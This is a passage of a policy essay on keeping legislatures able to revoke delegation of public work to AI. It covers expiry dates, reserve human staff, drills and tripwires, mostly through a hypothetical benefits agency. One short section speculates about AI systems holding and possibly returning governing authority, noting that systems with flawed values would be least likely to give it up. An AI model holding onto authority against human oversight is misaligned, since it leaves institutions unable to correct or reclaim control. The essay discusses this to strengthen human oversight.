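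The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The process has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work moved elsewhere. The total of 96 is one more than in 2023. About one review in six has led to an abolition, and one in fourteen to an outright abolition. Some agencies have gone through several reviews, so the share of agencies abolished is higher than the share of reviews that led to abolition.

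In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill to continue it. The reviewers had found that the commission was often passive in critical functions. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and ordered another, narrower review in 2028–29. A legislature could do the same with AI, keeping a delegation in place but moving it from an agency that supervised it badly to another agency.

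Most reviews change an agency instead of ending it. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. One review led it to cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. Because the legislature has to pass a bill to keep the agency, reformers can attach such changes to that bill. However, the commission compiled these figures about its own work, and they don't measure how many of the changes would have happened without an expiry date.

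Some reviews also carry no threat of abolition. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, nine of the 12 entities under review in 2024–25 were not subject to abolition. The legislature can also postpone an expiry date. A 2025 Texas bill proposed moving the juvenile justice department's expiry from 2027 to 2031, with a limited review in the meantime. In other states, the reviews often stopped. Thirty-six states passed broad sunset laws, beginning in 1976, but only 22 still used the process by 1992. That comparison measures how long states kept up their reviews, not how often a review ended an agency or a law.

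Texas's sunset law now also requires reviewers to assess whether an agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them, and how they affect its ability to achieve its goals. This comes close to a sunset review of delegation to AI, but the expiry date applies to the agency, not to its authority to use AI. The criterion also doesn't cover whether the agency could still do its work without the systems.

### Bundled renewals and missed reviews

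For many years, Britain's Parliament regularly passed an Expiring Laws Continuance Act, which listed temporary laws that were about to lapse and extended them all, usually for a year. The Ballot Act of 1872, which introduced the secret ballot, began as a temporary law that Parliament renewed this way for decades. In 1919 Parliament extended wartime powers over foreigners for one year, then renewed them annually until it replaced them with the Immigration Act of 1971. Members could object to a single law on the list, but rejecting the whole bill would also have ended laws that almost everyone wanted to keep. A legislature that put fifty AI permissions into one annual bill would face the same choice.

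The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 relied on frequent reviews. It grew out of a Senate committee that set out to study the only known emergency and found that four were in force. The Project On Government Oversight's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* describes three safeguards in the original law: an emergency would expire after a year unless renewed, Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider ending it every six months.

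None of the National Emergencies Act's limits on the president worked as planned. The president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them, so an emergency can continue past its annual expiry date without any action by Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and successive presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The Act also let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but this was a legislative veto of the kind that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

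The remaining check was a review every six months, when each house of Congress must "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency. In the House debate of 1975, Representative Romano Mazzoli said that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that a Senate committee considered the Iran emergency in two consecutive six-month periods in 1979 and 1980. It then finds no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending an emergency until the Congress of 2005–06. Congress had come to treat the reviews as optional. By February 2025 members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. An emergency continued whether or not Congress reviewed it, so missing a review had no consequences for members.

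When some members did try to force a vote, the House majority suspended the deadline for holding one. In February 2025 President Trump declared three emergencies to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Under the act, a committee must report on a resolution to end an emergency within 15 calendar days, and the full house votes within three more. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that the House adopted a rule to pause the count, and the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* quotes the wording, under which each remaining day of the session "shall not constitute a calendar day".

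Republican leaders blocked votes on the tariffs in this way for nearly a year, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). In February 2026 the House refused to extend the block. The next day it voted 219–211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans joining the Democrats (Desrochers and Hill, 2026). The vote was largely symbolic because the president could veto the resolution, but a majority opposed the emergency as soon as members had to take a position. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposes reversing the default, so that an emergency would end after about 30 days unless Congress approved it. Each renewal would also need approval.

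### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also obtain messages between those foreigners and Americans, and can search the results for information about Americans. Critics want them to get a warrant before those searches.

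Congress created the authority in 2008 with an expiry date, and each full renewal set a new one.

| Date | What Congress did | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created the authority | End of 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | End of 2017 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with new rules on searches | End of 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it in the annual defence act | April 2024 |
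| April 2024 | Renewed it with many changes | April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Extended it twice, by days and then weeks | 12 June 2026 |

A renewal bill gives lawmakers a chance to expand an authority as well as to limit it. Congress changed Section 702 mainly through renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and tightened oversight of searches involving politicians, the media and religious organisations. It also let the agencies collect information about the international drug trade and widened the range of companies that must help them.

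The renewals also became harder to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* records that the defence act extended the authority by less than four months. The Senate then passed the 2024 renewal shortly after the midnight deadline. Its two-year term was the shortest of any renewal up to then, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *After a bruising battle, FISA Section 702 lives On*. In April 2026 Congress extended the authority by ten days and then, The Washington Times (2026) reported, by another 45. The House had just passed a three-year renewal, 235 to 191, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, and the authority lapsed a week later.

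Only part of this dispute was about what the law should say. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes a group of Republicans who wanted a warrant requirement and Democrats who withheld support because they objected to Trump's choice of temporary intelligence chief. After the lapse, Trump said he would not approve a renewal without an unrelated elections bill. An expiry date gives bargaining power to anyone who must consent to the renewal, including people with no interest in the authority itself.

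The lapse had little immediate effect on surveillance. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they run out, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the orders' end date. The Speaker of the House had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the authority, but by July Roll Call found no sign of a rush to restore it, partly because collection continued. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter article, reports that the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection,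 though he still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

Supporters of Section 702 have considered adding it to a larger bill that Congress has to pass. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence act would include it. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen advocacy groups oppose the idea because they want an open debate and a vote on reforms. The groups add that AI is making it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. An authority can therefore expand in practice between renewals even if its wording stays the same.

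Even this soft lapse changed the bargaining, because people on both sides had learned, after 18 years, that a renewal could fail. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Representative Jim Himes, who favours renewal, urged officials to secure it before January, warning that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702".

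### What separates a review from a routine renewal

| | Texas agencies | British continuance acts | US emergencies | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case | Reviewers working for the legislature | The government | The president | Intelligence agencies, inspectors and outside groups |
| Dates | Staggered over 12 years | The same date for many laws | Each emergency's anniversary | One date for the whole authority |
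| Vote | A bill for each agency | One bill for all the laws | Usually none | Its own bill or part of a larger one |
| If Congress or parliament does nothing | The agency closes within a year | The laws lapse | The president can keep renewing | The authority ends, but existing orders continue |

The British laws would have expired by default, yet renewal was routine because one vote covered them all. American emergencies had separate dates, but Congress could ignore them without consequence. Texas combines expiry by default with separate bills, staggered dates, independent reviewers and a published report. It is also the only one of the four that has regularly ended some of what came up for renewal. But the cases differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much each feature contributes. Legislators may also find it easier to close a small licensing board than to give up a surveillance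 power.

A duty to hold a vote was easier to evade than an expiry date. The House could suspend the count of days toward a required vote by changing its own rules. It could not extend section 702 that way, because only a new law could change the expiry date. The authority to use AI should therefore expire on a date written into the statute, and only the legislature should be able to renew it.

For the benefits agency, sickness claims and housing claims would each have their own permission, expiry date and bill. Reviewers who worked for neither the agency nor its supplier would publish their findings some months before the vote, so that opponents had time to use them. As in Texas, they would first ask whether the state still needs the arrangement, because asking only whether the AI system meets its performance targets assumes that it should stay.

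### How soon the authority should expire

Twelve years may suit a licensing board, whose work changes slowly. AI systems change much faster. Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish without help, doubles every seven months. After m months it has grown by a factor of

2^(m/7)

Over one year that is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and over five years it is 2^(60/7), or about 380.

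| Time between decisions | Growth of the measure | A rule with that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | Congress's review of emergencies |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | British continuance acts |
| 2 years | 11-fold | Section 702, as renewed in 2024 |
| 5 years | 380-fold | Section 702, as renewed in 2012 |
| 12 years | 1.6 million-fold | Texas agencies |

The last row simply extends the trend, and few trends last that long, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. A 380-fold increase also doesn't mean that the system decides housing claims 380 times better, because checking a claimant's rent is no harder than it was. But the legislature would have based its approval on tests of a very different system. A better system might also deserve more authority, so a refusal needs a date for reconsideration too.

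Shorter terms quickly use up reviewers' and legislators' time. Texas has 134 entities on its sunset schedule, and its commission reviews an average of 22 every two years. If each entity were reviewed annually, the commission would face 268 reviews every two years, about twelve times as many. It would probably have to shorten the reviews or bundle the renewals, and then more frequent votes would lead to less reconsideration. One-year terms are therefore best kept for the few permissions whose misuse would do the most harm.

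Alternatively, the authority could expire whenever the agency adopts a major new model. The vote would then happen when the technology changes, but somebody would have to define "major", and a supplier can alter a model without renaming it. An agency that feared the vote might keep an outdated model with known faults. If the agency never changed the model, there would be no vote, even as caseworkers left and the definition of a simple claim widened. A fixed expiry date would force a vote even when changes are gradual like these, but a new model could be in use for years before that vote.

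The two methods work better together. A permission could cover one tested version of the system and end on a fixed date or when the agency replaced that version, whichever came first. It could end earlier if a measure of dependence reached a warning level. Small repairs would need an exception, which could apply if the repaired version decided at least 9,900 of 10,000 old claims the same way as the approved one. As with ratification, changes should be counted from the last approval, so each repaired version must be compared with the approved one.

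### When nobody else can process the claims

A well-timed vote is still useless if the legislature cannot afford to refuse. If the authority expired at each stage of the agency's automation, and the remaining caseworkers went back to 25 claims a day each, this is what would happen to its 10,000 daily claims:

| Stage when the authority expires | Caseworkers left | Claims a day they could decide | Claims a day left undecided |
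|---|---|---|---|
| The system drafts every decision | 100 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| The system decides simple claims | 80 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The system decides nearly all claims | 8 | 200 | 9,800 |

Suppose that, at the last stage, reviewers discover the fault that wrongly refuses 20 claims a day. Refusing renewal would leave 9,800 people a day without any decision, so the committee would almost certainly renew, perhaps with a written reprimand. The agency's managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to worry about the expiry date. A one-year closing period like the one in Texas would help only if the agency could recruit and train 392 caseworkers in that time, about 33 a month.

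By the end of the drafting stage, when a person still signs every decision, a lapse in the drafting permission would already leave three quarters of the claims undecided, so the first expiry date should fall before the staff leave. If the permission lasted six months and 380 caseworkers remained at the end, they could decide 9,500 claims a day without the system. The legislature could then refuse to renew the permission and deal with a manageable backlog.

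For an agency that already depends on the system, a smaller consequence would be more believable than a complete stop. When the permission lapsed, the system could keep approving claims but send every refusal to a caseworker. If it refuses 15% of its 9,800 daily claims, that is 1,470 a day, enough work for 59 caseworkers. A legislature might let that happen. But as section 702 shows, a lapse that changes almost nothing removes the urgency to decide. The restriction could therefore tighten each quarter, as fast as the agency can hire, for example by lowering the number of claims the system may approve.

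## What does it take to keep people able to do the work themselves?

The need to hire constrains that restriction only because the agency has let its caseworkers go. The other mechanisms also depend on people. When a legislature votes against a delegation or declines to raise a cap, or when a tripwire halts an AI system, people have to do the work right away. Without fallback capacity, the deciding body can still vote no, but nobody can carry out its decision.

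Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they maintain the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation needed to do so. In their summary, they do not explain how to run such an assessment or how many people to keep. Elections, payments, aviation and finance have more detailed rules. These rules concern other technologies, although the financial rule also covers AI services that banks buy.

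### The parts of fallback capacity

On the day the benefits agency switched off its AI system, it would need people who are trained in benefit law and have recent practice in deciding claims. A manager who last decided claims ten years ago has the training, but may not know the rules that have changed since and will probably be slow.

The caseworkers then need records they can read. If the system has stored each claim as scores and database links, someone has to reconstruct the case before deciding it. Ireland's health service had a similar problem in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led it to shut down its computers. Doctors and nurses still knew how to treat patients and went back to pen and paper, but many could not open earlier scans and test results.

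Equipment can fail even when everything else is ready. In July 2021 an attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop. Coop closed hundreds of shops, so even customers with cash couldn't buy food there.

Finally, people need legal authority to take over. In 2022 officials in Cochise County, Arizona, some of whom distrusted the voting machines, planned to count every ballot by hand. They had the paper ballots, but a judge ruled that state law did not allow a full hand count. At the benefits agency, caseworkers might lack the formal power to issue decisions, or permission to use a payment system that the supplier runs.

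A surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another. Four hundred experienced caseworkers would decide very few claims without readable files.

### What studies of skill loss have found

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

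The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The researchers adjusted for differences in sex and sedation between the two groups of patients, but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months; they may only have changed their habits.

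A Norwegian trial supports the more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same. The trial may have missed a small loss, because some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase and others may have improved simply with time.

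Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. That would help an institution that plans to stop using AI over several months, but would not help much in a sudden failure, when people have to perform well on the first day. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation and says existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

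In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the practice that operators need when the automation fails. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example. Faulty airspeed readings caused the automatic flight system to return control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. The official investigation listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

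Pilots lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though only two of them ever practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. When they navigated with older radio equipment, which none of them still practised, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

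The study did not test the same pilots before they relied on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But its results fit experiments from the 1970s, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills and lost much of the mental skill that flying requires. Deciding a benefit claim is almost entirely mental work. Casner and colleagues also found that the pilots' thoughts strayed from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to do worse on the mental tasks, so supervising a machine may preserve skill only if the supervisor pays attention.

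Recent experiments with AI chatbots suggest that people's ability to work unaided depends heavily on whether they keep thinking for themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in all. In one, participants solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, and then everyone solved three more without help. Those who had used the assistant got 71% of these right, compared with 77% for the rest. Among the assistant's users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The session lasted about fifteen minutes, so the effect can appear quickly, but the experiment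 doesn't show how it would develop over years.

Beginners may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work.

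Other trials found no harm, or a benefit. The Signal, an AI newsletter, reports on a trial in which 133 American patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months. On a final task without AI, the lawyers who had used it did better on average than those who had not. Senior lawyers accounted for most of this advantage. According to Yao (2026) in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, juniors who had used AI were more likely to do either well or badly, perhaps because some learned from the tool while others let it do the work. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a study in which law students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it, which surprised the researchers.

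The evidence suggests that an institution cannot judge its fallback capacity from work that people do with AI. Yao makes this point with data on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, but this pattern was weak among those who also competed in contests that ban AI. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as fewer failed attempts. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people who use AI forget how to do the work, but two people can produce the same assisted work and differ greatly in what they could do alone, and only a test without AI will tell them apart.

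### Rules that keep an older method alive

The older method in elections is to record votes on paper. A 2002 US law requires voting systems in federal elections to produce a permanent paper record that officials can audit by hand. Some early machines met this requirement by printing their stored records after voting ended, so voters could not check them. Most states have since moved to paper ballots that voters can inspect. In November 2020, officials in Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand in under a week. They found several thousand ballots that counties had missed and confirmed the winner.

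The paper was expensive, since Georgia had agreed the year before to pay about $107 million for its new voting system. The ballots listed the voter's choices in words, but the scanners counted a printed code that voters could not read. In 2024 the legislature voted to end that practice. Germany's constitutional court had applied a stricter principle in 2009, when it ruled against the voting machines used in the 2005 election because citizens without special knowledge could not check the essential steps of the count.

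Officials don't need to count everything by hand to keep the machines honest. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw random ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If two candidates are separated by a margin m, expressed as a fraction of the votes, and the officials accept at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result, they need on average about

6 / m²

ballots. A margin of ten percentage points takes about 600 ballots, however many people voted, and a margin of one point takes about 60,000. These audits test the machines, and they also give election workers regular practice at reading and counting ballots.

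Cash is the fallback for electronic payments. Since 2021 Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services, and no more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. The law did not require shops to accept it. In October 2024 Norway strengthened consumers' right to pay cash in most staffed shops, for purchases up to 20,000 kroner. Banks and shops bear the cost of both rules. As fewer people use cash, the machines, vans and guards cost almost as much as before, so each remaining cash payment becomes more expensive. Neither country regularly practises a day without cards. Such a drill might have revealed the weakness that closed Coop's shops.

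The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding circular, recommends that US airlines adopt procedures and training for manual flying. Separate regulations require their pilots to train in a simulator for certain manual manoeuvres and for a loss of reliable airspeed readings, which the crew of flight 447 failed to handle. Airlines have to provide the simulator time and take pilots off passenger flights for this training.

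The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports one of its critical or important functions. The plan must explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house, and the firm must test it sufficiently and review it regularly. Keeping a second option open takes staff time and sometimes requires duplicate systems. The act preserves a firm's freedom to leave a supplier, but it doesn't ensure that people can still do the work, because a bank could comply by planning to replace one AI model with another.

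| Rule | What it preserves | Main costs | How it is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper ballots | Records that people can count | Printing, storage and counting staff | Hand audits after elections in many states |
| Cash in Norway and Sweden | A way to pay without card networks | Machines, transport and security | Everyday use, but no regular national drill |
| Manual flying | Pilots' skills | Simulator time and instructors | Simulator exercises with simulated failures |
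| EU exit plans | The ability to leave a supplier | Planning and duplicate systems | The firm's own tests, which can be partly on paper |

Simulator training is the most demanding of the four tests because pilots have to do the work themselves, at full speed, while something is going wrong.

### How many people the benefits agency would need

The agency's caseworkers used to spend a little under twenty minutes on each claim. People who return to the work after years away would be slower, so a cautious plan might allow 30 minutes. With eight-hour days, 10,000 claims a day would then require

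10,000 × 0.5 / 8 = 625 people

That is over 50% more than the 400 it once employed. If the plan covers only the most urgent tenth, such as claimants who have no money for food or are about to lose their homes, the same calculation gives 62.5, which rounds up to 63 people.

If each person costs €50,000 a year, the larger reserve costs about €31 million and the smaller one about €3.2 million. The agency handles 2.5 million claims in a year of 250 working days, so the larger reserve adds €12.50 to the cost of each claim and the smaller one €1.26. These figures assume that everyone is at work every day. If a fifth of the staff are on leave, ill or in training, the agency must employ 79 people to have 63 at work.

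If the AI system normally picks out the urgent claims, people would have to take over that job too. At one minute per claim, sorting 10,000 claims would occupy another 21 people all day. The agency could avoid most of this work by putting a few plain questions at the top of the form, such as whether the claimant has received an eviction notice.

The other 9,000 claims a day would wait, and after four working weeks the backlog would reach 180,000. A reserve of 63 therefore suits a breakdown that lasts days or weeks. To end the delegation for good, the legislature would need a way to grow the staff from 63 caseworkers to several hundred. The small reserve would still help with that, because an agency without any practised caseworkers has nobody to train new ones.

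The agency could also make the work easier by paying every claimant a flat provisional amount during a breakdown and checking the details later. Canada did something similar in 2020, when it paid people who had lost work in the pandemic C$2,000 for every four weeks, largely on their own word. The money arrived quickly, but in 2022 the country's auditor general found that C$4.6 billion in pandemic benefits had gone to ineligible people. An agency that plans to use a simple rule in an emergency should decide beforehand how much error it will accept and whether claimants will have to repay.

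### Practice rotations, drills and idle staff

Reserve staff will lose their skills if they sit idle, so the agency has to give them real claims. It could have people decide the urgent tenth every day without AI, but then they would see only one kind of case. Rotating staff through claims work would give them more variety and the agency a larger reserve. Suppose the agency trains 315 employees who mostly do other jobs, such as answering the telephone or investigating fraud, and each spends one day a week deciding claims, so that 63 are doing so on any given day. In an emergency, all 315 could decide 16 claims each, or 5,040 a day, about half the total. The agency would have to pay for more training, and each person would get less practice than a full-time caseworker.

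The amount of practice people need will vary with the work. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which beginners trained on a simulator for keyhole surgery. Five months later they did slightly worse on the simulator but about as well as before when they operated on a live pig. The research on pilots suggests that mental skills may need more frequent practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) proposes that surgeons follow aviation's example by deliberately maintaining their ability to work without AI and having it assessed periodically. For caseworkers, practice should mean deciding from the original file before seeing the system's answer, because approving drafts would not train them to decide cases themselves.

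A drill tests whether the institution as a whole can do the work, which individual practice doesn't show. The agency could take the AI system out of use in one region for a day and record how long staff take to sign their first decision, how many claims they settle and how many of those decisions an independent reviewer would change. The drill would also reveal missing passwords, unreadable files and managers who don't know who may authorise a payment. The AI system could keep processing the same claims without showing staff its results, so that the agency can compare the two sets of decisions and pay claimants on time if caseworkers don't reach their claims.

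If managers know the date of a drill, they can recall retired staff, postpone leave and clear the backlog first. They would then learn what the agency can do with a month's preparation, which is useful for a planned withdrawal but not for a breakdown. Surprise drills better show how the agency would cope on an ordinary day. They are also more disruptive, so it makes sense to begin with small ones and to exempt payments that people need that day.

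Even a successful drill does not protect the reserve for long, because keeping people ready to replace an AI system looks more wasteful the better the system works. The United States gave up a similar fallback in 2010, when it closed Loran-C, a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft could use if satellite navigation failed. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. In 2018 Congress called for a new land-based backup for GPS timing signals within two years, if money was available, but the deadline passed without one.

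A manager who cuts the reserve saves money this year, while the harm may fall on a successor many years later. Companies have another reason to cut, because spare staff put them at a disadvantage against rivals. The minimum reserve should therefore be set in a statute or in the terms of the permission, where managers can't change it. The rule should also set a consequence for failure. For instance, if the agency can't decide 1,000 claims in a surprise drill, it might have to stop cutting staff and let the system settle fewer claims alone until it passes.

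### If AI systems hand authority back

People need to stay able to do the work in case they want to take authority back, and also in case AI systems return it. The systems might conclude that the handover was a mistake by people's own standards, because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than it had seemed. They might finish a limited task, such as getting the world through a crisis. They might find that they could not continue without becoming more capable, and that nobody could make them trustworthy at that level. Even systems with flawed values might be honest enough to report the flaw and step aside.

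This is speculation about systems that do not yet exist, and the worst systems would be the least likely to give up authority. But the possibility that some would is a reason to keep parliaments, courts and ministries after a handover, since somebody has to be there to receive the authority. Keeping their buildings, titles and elections would not be enough, because legislators who only comment on AI proposals would lose the ability to govern without them. Institutions also gain most from delegating difficult and expensive decisions, which are the ones that build judgement. So people would have to keep making some consequential decisions themselves, and accept that some would be worse than those the AI systems would have made.

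A wider objection is that people may become unable to do the work at an acceptable standard. This can happen even if nobody loses any skill, because AI can raise the standard. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital that switched off its AI would miss growths that patients had come to expect it to find. In other fields there may be no older method to return to. For example, engineers cannot go back to maintaining a system by hand if AI wrote it and no person has ever understood it.

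The objection is right about small faults. In the earlier example, the fault caused 20 of 9,800 claims a day to be wrongly refused, or about 0.2%. Caseworkers under pressure might well make more mistakes than that, so the agency should repair such a fault while the system keeps running and send only the refusals to people. A full fallback is for when the system has failed badly or the legislature wants the decisions back for reasons other than accuracy. In those cases people only have to do better than a broken system or no decisions at all, even if they do worse than the AI system at its best.

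The legislature should therefore set the minimum standard for human performance before it approves the delegation. For example, it could require that people be able to decide urgent claims within three days and get at least 95% of them right. Later drills would measure the agency against that standard, not against the AI system's latest results. If people could not meet any standard the public would accept, the legislature should know this before the first vote, because it would be approving a delegation it could not take back.

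## Which measurements could trigger a decision before dependence is too deep?

A standard set before the first vote is useful later only if somebody notices when the agency's staff are about to fall below it. An expiry date can come years too late for that. A tripwire requires the legislature to act when measured dependence reaches a level it chose in advance. AI companies and researchers have begun to publish measurements that could serve as tripwires, most of them about AI research itself, but hardly any are tied to a required decision.

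### The parts of a tripwire

American stock exchanges have a tripwire with all the parts that such a rule needs. For most of the trading day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous close. The index is the measure, 7% is the threshold, the exchanges do the measuring, and the response is a halt, after which trading resumes by default. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Nobody had to argue about whether the market had crossed the threshold, because everyone could see the index and it updated by the second.

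Dependence on AI is slower to measure and easier to dispute, so a legislature would have to settle more beforehand. For the benefits agency, the measure could be the number of claims that staff can decide in a day without the AI system, and the threshold could be 5,000. The national audit office would measure this with a surprise drill. A result below 5,000 would immediately bar the agency from cutting staff or widening the system's authority. The legislature would then have 60 days to vote on whether the delegation may continue, and if it did not vote, the freeze would stay.

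Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that develop their own successors, similarly says that a credible coordinated pause in AI development has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Drafters easily forget the condition for lifting. At the agency, that condition could be two drills in a row above 5,000, since one good result may be luck.

### Use, influence and the difficulty of stopping

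People often use "dependence" for three different quantities. Use is the amount of work that goes through the AI system. Influence is how much the system's output determines the result. The difficulty of stopping is what the institution would lose, and for how long, if it stopped using the system. At the benefits agency, the three quantities changed at different times.

| Stage | Claims a day the system drafts or decides | Claims a day it decides alone | Claims a day staff could decide without it |
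|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Drafting | 10,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Simple claims | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Nearly all claims | 9,800 | 9,800 | 200 |

A tripwire set to fire when the system decides half of all claims alone would not fire until the simple-claims stage, when staff could handle only a fifth of the work without the system. A tripwire on staff capacity would have fired during the drafting stage, as caseworkers retired and before the system decided any claims alone.

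Influence is the hardest of these to measure. The obvious candidate is how often people override the system, but the same override rate can describe very different offices. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong and c is the share of wrong drafts that caseworkers catch, then

override rate = e · c

A rate of 1% could mean that 1% of the drafts are wrong and caseworkers catch them all, or that 10% are wrong and caseworkers catch a tenth of them, leaving errors in 9 of every 100 claims. The agency can measure c directly by planting wrong drafts. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, recommends such tests for finding people who rubber-stamp AI decisions. A reader replied that the tests mostly cover failures that are easy to stage, and miss institutions that are slow to act on an error someone has spotted or that avoid acting for fear of liability. The agency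 could therefore also record how long it takes to correct a claim after a caseworker flags it.

A tripwire has to protect the ability to refuse, and drills come closest to measuring that ability. They are also the most expensive to run, which may be why most of the AI measures people have proposed or already publish concern use.

### Candidates for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues give the most extensive list of what a country might track. For the economy, they suggest reporting an AI share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They add political measures, such as the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and cultural ones, such as the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI.

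AI's share of GDP would fit into statistics that governments already compile, but it measures what is spent on AI, which may be very little. The benefits agency's system replaced 392 caseworkers, who at €50,000 each cost €19.6 million a year. If the supplier charges €2 million a year, AI adds only about that much to GDP, even though it has taken over nearly all the agency's decisions. This measure understates AI's influence more as AI gets cheaper.

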